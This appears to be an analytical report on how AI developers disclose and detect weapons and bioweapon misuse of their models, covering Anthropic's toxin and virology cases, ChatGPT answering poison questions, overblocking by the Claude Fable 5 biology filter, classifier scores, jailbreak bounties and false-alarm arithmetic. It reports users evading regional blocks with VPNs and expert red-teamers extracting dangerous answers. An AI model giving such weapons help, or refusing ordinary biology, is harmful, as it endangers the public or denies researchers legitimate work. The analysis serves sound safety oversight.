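The classifier mostly did not intervene in either toxin project, which Anthropic says was "by design". Anthropic had built it to stop novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A trained scientist, by contrast, might be designing a new molecule that could become a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic argues that no filter can tell helpful requests of this kind from harmful ones, because they look the same. It concludes that it should offer molecular design capabilities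 only to users it has vetted.

Stricter filters are possible, but they also block harmless work. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, came with blocks on a wide range of biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, so the toxin researchers would probably have had a harder time on Fable 5, but biologists doing legitimate work would have run into the same restrictions.

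Anthropic banned the toxin researchers in May 2026 because they were using Claude from unsupported regions. It is unclear whether the company would have acted because of their research alone if they had lived in a country it serves.

### "Blocked" in the headlines, and the 30-day sweep

Many headlines nevertheless said that Anthropic had blocked the attempts. The New York Times used the word "blocked", as did two ABC News headlines, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) and *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026), and McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Gounder's subtitle said the company had blocked "five concerning chats", although the influenza case alone involved thousands of messages.

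The word is defensible if it refers to the bans, which cut off the accounts Anthropic had found. Most readers would probably take it to mean that Claude had refused to help. Claude did refuse to help with the chikungunya application. In the other four cases, the scientists got weeks of assistance, a finished grant application or help designing molecules before they lost their accounts.

Some coverage also overstated what the scientists were doing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had written only that the work could support such development. It concluded that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of significant dual-use research associated with "state actors of concern"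 (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). That last phrase is much more pointed than the statement that nobody necessarily meant harm, and it may have encouraged the more alarming reports.

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable. To get a wider view, it also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though, as Gounder notes, Anthropic didn't say how many. Claude's contribution to those ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research. McPhillips described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, without mentioning that most were civilian science.

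Because the search covered only institutions that already worried Anthropic, it can't show how common dual-use research is among Claude's users in general. It suggests that scientists at these institutions use Claude regularly despite the regional ban, and mostly for ordinary scientific work, though the five cases alone could easily give the opposite impression.

### Do the cases point to weapons programmes?

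Andrew Weber, who was responsible for the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, read Anthropic's findings before publication. He told The New York Times that they were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. He added that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, and that AI companies should deny those countries' researchers access.

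Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also read the findings in advance. She thought they gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. She warned that such people could "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate.

Both readings are firmer than Anthropic's own. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

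Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that it was impossible to determine whether the research was related to a state weapons programme. He said there is nothing suspicious about studying the pathogens, because they currently threaten public health in various parts of the world. He added that a military institute may simply want to protect its troops, as the American military does when it sponsors research on infectious diseases.

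He has a point about the pathogens, but it answers only part of the concern. The chikungunya application troubled Anthropic because of the plan to enhance the virus and the place where the work would happen. Two of the five cases were mainly about toxins, and the argument about local disease doesn't help much with those.

Koblentz also suggested that the efforts to get around Anthropic's access controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or that scientists could simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity similarly told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the help that colleagues in the United States and Europe already get. This innocent explanation seems right for the disguised locations, because a scientist in a blocked country has to hide where they are to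 use Claude at all, whatever the research. It is less convincing for the vague progress reports, since leaving out the name of a toxin doesn't help anyone get past a regional block.

Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic may have some of this information, but it has withheld the names and countries, so outsiders can't apply his test or tell whether Weber's reading is right. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that scientists with government ties in countries Anthropic doesn't serve are using Claude for some research that a weapons programme could also use.

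Koblentz studies biodefence policy and is not a virologist. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked in a US Defense Department laboratory, raised a more general doubt before the cases became public. He compares viruses to complex machines in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. According to the article, making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. This is a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a weapons maker, but it is less reassuring about the people in Anthropic's virus cases, who seem to have had the training and laboratories already.

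Many security specialists worry more about amateurs than about scientists. The Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of more than 100 participants in September 2026. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70 percent of them said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents thought the main danger was that AI would lower barriers for less skilled people and states. Anthropic's five cases offer almost no evidence about that danger, since all of the users were scientists.

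### What people asked ChatGPT

The best-known evidence about less skilled users concerns ChatGPT and comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026, rather than from a disclosure by OpenAI. According to *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the newspaper's sources were current and former employees of major AI companies, including OpenAI, and policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

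These sources said that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they continued afterward. The Journal strongly implied that they came from real users rather than staff testing the model. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, which at least partly confirms the reports.

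"Hundreds of users asked about biological weapons" would be a much more frightening claim than the one OpenAI confirmed, because a contagious pathogen could kill people on other continents, whereas a poison may kill one person or a household. Hundreds is also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, although the figure can include only the people whom someone noticed.

Some of them got usable answers. The Journal described ChatGPT as giving instructions "patiently", and employees said that a high-school biology student could have followed them. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some to be "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. Pearl doesn't say how many answers were judged that way, or whether they were about poisons or pathogens, which would be very different failures. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions a user who went on to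 make anything. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them for safety before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It banned the users but reportedly did not tell the authorities. The bans support its claim that it can identify such people, but if it finds them late, they can still use the instructions they have already read.

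The employees also complained about how OpenAI rated GPT-5's danger. According to The Decoder's summary, the company internally flagged the model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding troubling answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn.

OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason for lowering the rating, such as new tests showing that the model was less helpful to novices than the company had feared. The Decoder reports no reason for the change, and the reply that Pearl describes covers safety testing in general without defending the new rating. The outside expert review doesn't resolve the disagreement either. It found that some answers were accurate, but the rating was about whether such answers would enable an untrained person to do harm.

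Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. They may have been partly putting business before safety, but Anthropic also responded to a similar problem with Fable 5 by blocking less, while keeping virology and toxicology restricted. The Decoder doesn't say whether OpenAI's executives wanted similar exceptions.

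## How complete and how trustworthy are the disclosures?

The Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI, disclosed that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI published at least three threat reports between the first of those requests and the article, and none of the three includes a weapons case. The reports may be accurate, but they are clearly not a full account of what the company found.

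### What each developer publishes

OpenAI's threat reports mostly concern hacking, fraud and propaganda. The October 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues comes closest to military matters. It describes accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, whose users broke OpenAI's national security policies but wanted proposals for systems to monitor social media. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, fake law firms, influence operations and a case of "virtual targeting". In that case, users who were probably in China asked about American individuals and federal buildings and drafted emails to officials and policy analysts, rather than seeking help with military targeting.

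The reports then became narrower. OpenAI followed the June report on Chinese propaganda with *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and, in October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which described one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. OpenAI's *Security* index also lists a September report about a campaign to copy the company's models. None of these reports is about weapons work.

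Part of the explanation is probably that OpenAI's threat reports mainly cover organised operations, rather than one man asking about explosives. The company addressed that kind of danger separately in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April post that opens with mass shootings and bombing attempts. That post gives no cases either, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that it doesn't mention any specific act of violence associated with ChatGPT.

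Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, mostly about hacking. Anthropic mentions two from 2026, one from Google about the covert copying of AI models and one from Microsoft about hackers who used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. An earlier Google report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), found Iranian government-backed hackers using the company's Gemini model to research defence organisations, but that is closer to spying than to building a weapon.

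Meta's threat reports have mainly covered fake accounts on its social networks. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has released many of its models as open-weight, so it can't see what people do with them. Researchers connected with the Chinese army built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model, and the public learned of it in November 2024 from Reuters, which had found the work in academic papers. xAI and the big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have no well-known series of misuse reports.

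Some information about the Chinese companies' users has come from Anthropic. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, while telling the customers they were using Moonshot's own model. Anthropic judged that one of these customers, whose requests concerned surveillance, was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. Anthropic would not have seen the requests if Moonshot had answered them itself.

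That leaves Anthropic as the only one of these developers with a published set of weapons cases, six conventional and five biological. An AI developer that publishes no weapons cases may have had none, may not have looked, or may have found some and kept them private, so the published cases don't show that people developing weapons prefer Claude. At least one other company probably had part of the virologists' case on its own servers, but Anthropic did not name it publicly, so outsiders cannot ask it what it saw.

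### The missing totals

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Choosing cases this way makes sense for warning people about new dangers, but it can't show how common weapons work is. To judge that, readers would need to know how many accounts Anthropic examined, how many it suspected, how many it banned for weapons work and how many of those cases it left out, and the company gives none of these figures. The 30-day search that found about 35 research efforts comes closest, but Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or institutions it searched.

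Both companies publish precise figures on other subjects. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the number of child-safety reports and government requests for user data. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure for reports to the police. Anthropic publishes the number of fake accounts and copied exchanges.

| Subject | Published figure |
|---|---|
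| Child-safety reports to the American clearing house, January–June 2026 (OpenAI) | 126,597 |
| Government requests for user data, January–June 2026 (OpenAI) | 620 for data other than content, 146 for content, 28 emergency requests |
| Referrals to law enforcement, July–September 2026 (Rijo) | More than 200 |
| Networks disrupted, February 2024–October 2025 (Nimmo and colleagues) | More than 40 |
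| Exchanges that Alibaba used to copy Claude, May–July 2026 (Anthropic) | More than 151 million |
| A fake dating network, two weeks in April 2026 (Anthropic) | More than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people contacted |
| Accounts that either company examined or banned over weapons work | No total |

Some of the differences arise because American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, which means OpenAI has to keep count. Copied exchanges are also easier to count than weapons projects, because an investigator has to decide whether a conversation about sensors or viruses is part of a weapons project.

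But Anthropic could probably have disclosed more. In another chapter, on Iranian users building spyware, it writes that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. A similar figure for the Yemeni rocket group would have shown readers a lot about how well the safeguards worked, and probably would not have helped the group.

A total isn't always informative, however. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200 police referrals. The number could have risen because more users were making threats, because the company was monitoring more closely, or because it had lowered its threshold for contacting the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report would be much more useful for judging weapons misuse if it separated weapons requests from threats and other violence, and gave the number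 of users the company had reviewed.

The published cases are also skewed by geography. At least ten of Anthropic's eleven involve users in places where the company doesn't offer Claude. Weapons work may be concentrated there, but these users also had to disguise their location, which gives investigators an extra reason to look at their accounts and Anthropic an extra reason to ban them. An engineer at an arms company in a country that Anthropic serves, with an ordinary business account, would raise less suspicion. Publishing a case about such a customer would also be more awkward, commercially and legally. Because the disclosures don't show which of these explanations is right, they are good evidence that some people in China and Russia use Claude for weapons work but reveal little about other countries.

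### What an outsider can check

An influence operation has to appear in public to have any effect, so outsiders can often check a report about one. OpenAI's August report accused a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute of being a front for Russian propaganda. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was a paper on migration that the website credited to an Australian professor of food science. Anyone can look up the original papers and see whether OpenAI is right.

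Hacking leaves traces too, on victims' computers and in the records of security companies. One group of Chinese-language accounts in the October 2025 report overlapped with hackers whom the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one case, according to Nimmo and colleagues, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address used to open a ChatGPT account. Anthropic's chapters on hacking and fraud list web domains, network addresses and app names, which other companies can search for in their own records.

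The weapons and biology chapters have nothing comparable. They contain summaries, diagrams of how far each project had progressed and, in the electronic warfare case, a chart of the weapons the user mentioned most. Anthropic publishes no code and no dated log of requests. It doesn't give the date of the failed rocket test, which people who track launches could have compared with their own records. Governments may have received these details privately.

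Some of the difference arises because a grant application or a guidance program may never leave the user's computer, so Anthropic may have no public trace to point to. Readers therefore have to trust the company more in the weapons cases than in the propaganda cases, although the weapons claims are more serious.

Even an AI developer may not know whether its users are telling the truth. In one romance scam, the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify either claim. Weapons developers could also exaggerate to impress a sponsor or make a proposal look better. Anthropic's evidence is stronger where it could see the work itself, such as the Russian drone team's code running on circuit boards, than where it relies on a user's description of a job, a customer or a source of funding.

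### The case for distrust, and the replies

Scepticism about the weapons cases began almost at once. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. Combs also mentions a wider accusation that AI companies create panic to show how powerful their models are.

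The complaint about verification is mostly right, for the reasons above. The accusation about motives is harder to judge, because the same disclosure can be both a warning and an advertisement. For example, Anthropic's report that the Yemeni group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers would alarm an arms control official, but it might also interest a company that wants to cut its software costs.

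The disclosures also support the companies' political positions. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that developers should vet the users of sensitive capabilities and keep enough data to detect misuse, and in the same publication it accuses seven Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. OpenAI's June report has a similar problem. It describes Chinese accounts that posted complaints about data centres and electricity prices, while OpenAI itself depends on new data centres and calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI acknowledges that the debate is legitimate and found that the posts got little or no attention. It says they were still worth reporting because they show which arguments Chinese operators are testing.

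Anthropic's plan to go public is a reason to read its published cases carefully, but it is weak evidence that the company distorted anything. According to Fortune, Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, less than seven weeks after it published the cases. A company about to sell shares has an interest in looking capable and responsible. But Anthropic had already published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, so another in September 2026 was not unusual. Investors might also worry about a product that helped an armed group with a rocket.

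Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented the cases. It says it gave information about some of them to governments and other AI companies, any of which could have contradicted it. False claims about its own product shortly before a share sale would also have exposed it to lawsuits. Several of the details are embarrassing, especially how quickly the virologists' platform recovered from the bans, and a company making up a success story would probably have left them out.

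A more realistic worry is that developers choose what to disclose and emphasize in ways that overstate or understate the danger. Critics usually suspect them of exaggerating, but developers also have reasons to keep quiet about their worst failures, such as a dangerous answer from a model that nobody noticed for months. The Wall Street Journal's reporting on ChatGPT suggests that this bias toward silence is real.

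According to The New York Times, outside experts, including Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, read the biology findings before publication. This is useful because experts can notice a claim that makes no scientific sense and judge whether the cases described are plausible and worrying. But reading the findings isn't an audit, because it doesn't involve searching the accounts or choosing which cases to examine. An expert who receives five summaries can't tell whether there were fifty other cases.

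Sharing data with rivals may be a stronger check, and it has worked in public at least once. Nimmo and colleagues write that Anthropic's published account of an influence operation allowed OpenAI to connect it with a group whose ChatGPT accounts it had closed the year before, so two companies with separate records had found the same people. No weapons case has been publicly corroborated this way. If one of the companies that Anthropic warned about the virologists' platform confirmed what it found on its own service, that would add more to the case's credibility than another expert's opinion.

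Anthropic's fear that naming the scientists could endanger them seems reasonable, given how thin the evidence of intent is. Another reason to withhold details, in the weapons cases as well, is that describing how users got past the safeguards, or how investigators caught them, would help the next group. The company applies this caution unevenly, since its chapter on copying describes several tricks that Chinese laboratories used to extract Claude's reasoning.

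Both reasons justify leaving out names and methods, but they don't explain why the totals are missing. Publishing the number of accounts that Anthropic banned for weapons work in a year would not identify a scientist or teach anyone to evade a classifier.

### Cases that came from police, courts and the press

Cases that became public without a developer's help are another test of how complete the disclosures are. Matthew Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT before the Las Vegas explosion are known because police investigated the explosion and released them. OpenAI's threat reports from October 2025 onwards don't discuss the case, although by then there was little left to reveal about it.

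The second case became public through a federal criminal complaint. In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. In the complaint, filed against a suspected accomplice, authorities alleged that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They did not name the program, so outsiders can't tell which developer could have noticed the requests or whether it did. The record also doesn't show how much the answers mattered, since the bomber could have relied on other sources to build the device.

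In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who went on to carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The case is about violence more than help with a weapon, but it shows that a developer can identify and ban a dangerous person without disclosing it in its threat reports.

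The largest body of outside evidence concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of the group's use of AI. *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026) reports that the study draws mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members. *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026) discusses the study's fieldwork and describes weapons design, tactics and technical support as the main uses.

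The study covers both main factions of the movement, JAS and the Islamic State's West African branch, ISWAP. Gallo (2026), in *Boko Haram e chatbot, il rapporto Cambridge sull'uso dell'IA per esplosivi*, writes that the factions reportedly used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to plan attacks, modify explosives and drones, and review operations afterwards. Some of the help was much more mundane. Fighters asked how to adapt motorcycles to jump defensive trenches and had technical material translated, according to *Boko Haram’s AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* (2026), a summary of The New York Times' coverage. According to the same summary, the big technology companies replied that they had strengthened their protections.

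*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) adds that the fighters used Chinese chatbots as well as American ones. Former members said that foreign operatives had trained them and that their laptops came with VPN and encryption software. If so, a developer might have seen what looked like a few customers in another country asking about motorcycles and drones, with nothing to connect them to Nigeria.

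These interviews depend on memory, and former fighters may want to play down their own part or tell a researcher something interesting. Juelich must have spoken to many of them more than once, which makes it easier to catch inconsistencies, but 27 people can't show how common the practice is among thousands of fighters. Without transcripts of the conversations with the models, it is also hard to know which model gave which answer. But former fighters can describe what happened after those conversations ended, which Anthropic could only guess at when the Yemeni group's rocket failed.

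The study came out two months before Anthropic's September publication, which has no Nigerian case among its six. Anthropic may have found these users but thought their case less novel than a missile programme, they may have used Claude before the period the publication covers, or Anthropic may never have found them. The company's list therefore doesn't show that armed groups rarely use AI models. Boko Haram's members needed much less sophisticated help than the Yemeni group, and a search for missile guidance code would probably have missed them.

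## How do developers detect weapons work, and what gets through?

Much weapons work resembles something harmless. A Boko Haram fighter who asks a chatbot how to make a motorcycle jump a trench is asking a question much like one from a motocross rider. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use several safeguards. They write rules, train their models to refuse, run separate programs that check requests and answers, block certain countries, search stored conversations, and investigate and ban accounts. Each safeguard uses different information, and most of the disclosed cases got past several of them.

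### From the rules to the ban

The usage policy mainly serves to define what the other safeguards should stop and to give the company grounds for closing an account. It can't detect anything, and contract terms are unlikely to deter someone who is building a missile.

The next barrier is the model itself, which developers train on harmful requests paired with suitable replies until it declines similar requests on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's biology examples come partly from real traffic and partly from invented threat scenarios. OpenAI also trains the model to resist jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse.

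A well-trained model can respond to the meaning of a whole conversation rather than to suspicious words, but it usually can't check whether a user who claims to work at a vaccine laboratory really does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the older Opus 5. Mythos also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. More capable models are therefore not always better at refusing, which is one reason to have a separate check.

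Classifiers provide that check. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules for what to allow and block, produces training examples from them, and trains the classifier on those examples. The company also blocks a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless but close to something dangerous. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, rather than refusing it.

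OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flags those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then classifies the kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks the most dangerous answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model as it writes, and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

A classifier is only useful for the subjects its developer trained it on. OpenAI's two-stage system covers biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, so a request for missile guidance code would probably not trigger it. The company would then have to rely on the model to refuse or on a later investigation. Anthropic's classifiers for explosives and weapons development are recent, and the company announced them without performance figures.

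Regional blocks reject connections that seem to come from certain places, whatever the user asks, so they can stop a weapons scientist whose questions look innocent. But a VPN or a rented American server is often enough to get around them. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of a connection from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. Users who show no such signs may never have to verify their identity.

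Developers can also search past conversations. This lets them use slower, more accurate models than a live service allows, look at months of an account's history, and apply lessons from one case to older records. Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to certain state institutions was one such review.

Even so, Anthropic wrote in its first risk report, from February 2026, that it had "de-emphasized" monitoring after the fact to find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, because the results had not been actionable enough. This doesn't contradict the company's later work, since looking for jailbreaks is a narrower task than investigating suspicious users. But a search for jailbreaks would not have found any of the toxin research, because the users didn't need them. These cases are a good reason to search old records for more than jailbreaks.

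Human investigators can combine all this with account data, shared internet addresses and tips from other companies. In the chikungunya case, an automated system would probably have recorded the blocked grant application as a success and triggered no further review, but Anthropic's staff kept investigating and found the virologists' platform.

Before resorting to a ban, OpenAI says it can monitor an account more closely, switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses more dual-use requests, or ask the user to apply for vetted access. Businesses that offer OpenAI's models to their own customers can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. A business that wanted to hide its customers would presumably leave the identifier out.

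### How well do the filters score?

The most detailed recent figures concern biology and come from the GPT-6 Astra system card, which OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone: safe answers to the most severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, model alone: safe answers to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, model alone: harmless requests it did not refuse | 98.9% | 97.8% |
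| SecureBio, with safeguards: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

OpenAI measured the first three rows with prompts kept out of training. The prompts came from real traffic, invented examples and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards). The scores cover only the model's answers, not the two-stage monitor. OpenAI tested that monitor separately on difficult borderline cases and says the second stage performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

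SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote its own requests and decided which ones a model should refuse. The safeguarded version of Astra answered about one in six of those, not counting evasive answers, which SecureBio treated as refusals. OpenAI's own result looks much better, but the two organisations probably disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio has noted that the answers that get through vary a lot in how risky they are. Together, the results probably suggest that Astra rarely helps with requests that OpenAI considers severe, but fairly often helps with requests that an outside specialist would want it to refuse.

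In both tests, systems with stricter safeguards also refused more harmless requests. The share refused rose from 1 percent to almost 5 percent in SecureBio's test and doubled from about 1 to 2 percent in OpenAI's.

Anthropic's August figure for Fable 5, an 85 percent cut in biology blocks, compares the new classifier with the old one. It doesn't show how many dangerous requests either missed. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

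Before the August update, an outside tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 a set of 120 ordinary exam questions, and the system blocked 43 of them. Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, answered all 120. Fable 5's system blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, which suggests that the classifier was reacting to biology in general more than to danger. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but 15 out of 15 is unlikely to be chance.

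Jailbreaks are harder to measure. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many dangerous questions, and more than 100 people a month were taking part as of February. The company had predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none that had become public since May 2025, but it had found some privately, and they took longer to fix than it had hoped.

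OpenAI hired four private firms to attack Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria. OpenAI's own staff, who could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that gave help with cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A failure by hired testers to find a serious jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

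Both companies accept that the occasional dangerous answer will get through. They expect a novice to need repeated help over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a safeguard that usually works would still stop the project. Anthropic concedes it isn't certain of this. thezvi objects that someone might lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which a single conversation could supply. The objection seems strongest for trained people, since a virologist or a rocket engineer may be stuck on one problem, while a student with no laboratory skills has dozens to solve.

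### What scientists got out of the chatbots

Scientists have also tested the public chatbots, and some gave the transcripts to The New York Times. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes tests by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. ChatGPT described a way to spread biological material over an American city, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock farming, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt considered some of the other answers too dangerous to share.

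In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could kill large numbers of people. According to Dance, the instructions were accurate and covered which raw materials to buy. A colleague carried the unassembled parts in test tubes to a White House meeting on biological risks. Esvelt is an expert and could tell which instructions were right, so the demonstration is better evidence of the model's knowledge than of what an amateur could have done with it.

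Ynetnews summarises two other tests from the same investigation. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a dangerous pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it, and raised points that Relman had not thought to ask about. The company then added safeguards, but Relman thought they were inadequate. A second, anonymous scientist asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol to make a virus that once caused a pandemic, and got thousands of words in reply. The scientist judged the answer partly wrong but still useful to someone who meant harm.

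The companies disputed what this proved. Google said its newer models would refuse some of the more serious requests. OpenAI said the example involving a city did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said plausible text is very different from what a person would need to act.

These replies are partly reasonable. None of the testers tried to make a weapon from the answers, and experts who spend hours looking for bad answers will find more than an ordinary user would. But Relman's and Esvelt's results show that safeguards failed on requests about pathogens and mass harm, where the companies have put in the most effort. The companies have given conventional weapons less attention, and the results there could easily be worse.

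### Ten conversations in a hundred million

Weapons work is extremely rare among requests to AI models, so almost everything that even an excellent classifier flags will be innocent.

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and 10 of them are weapons work. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the weapons conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

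- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10 a day.
- False alarms: 99,999,990 × 0.001, or about 100,000 a day.
- Chance that any one alarm is real: about 1 in 10,500.

If a person needed five minutes to judge each alarm, the developer would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. Each would read 96 conversations a day and see a real case about once every 110 working days. People who see almost nothing but false alarms tend to stop looking carefully, so a reviewer might well dismiss a real case.

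Perfect detection would catch only one more weapons conversation every two days, so reducing false alarms matters more. For half of all alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 10 million. That is roughly 10,000 times lower than the false-alarm rate in the example, which is already ambitious. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi wrote as if Fable's safeguards were sending about 5 percent of requests to a weaker model at the time, and treated 1 percent and then 0.1 percent as goals.

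A developer can tolerate many false alarms if the only consequence is a blocked answer, because most of the 100,000 users would be annoyed and rephrase the question. But it can't send 100,000 conversations to investigators, and it certainly can't ban 100,000 people or report them to the police. So companies can block answers automatically on fairly weak evidence, but they need much stronger evidence before a person looks at an account.

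A second filter could reduce the number of false alarms. If a slower model rechecked every alarm in the example, kept 90 percent of the real ones and threw out 99.9 percent of the false ones, investigators would get about 100 false alarms and 8 or 9 real ones, which a small team could handle. In practice the second filter would probably do worse, because the harmless conversations that the first filter wrongly flagged are the ones that most resemble weapons work.

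Anthropic had to carry out a real search of this kind in 2026, after finding a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biology classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record used to send suspicious traffic to review.

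The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. Sonnet flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have been dual-use.

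The search produced about a hundredth as many alarms as the rate in the example would have, but it found no confirmed case. Most of the sorting depended on knowing who the users were. Anthropic could set aside 1,135 conversations because it knew the people in them were doing their jobs, and it rarely knows that about members of the public. Nobody knows how many dangerous conversations Sonnet missed.

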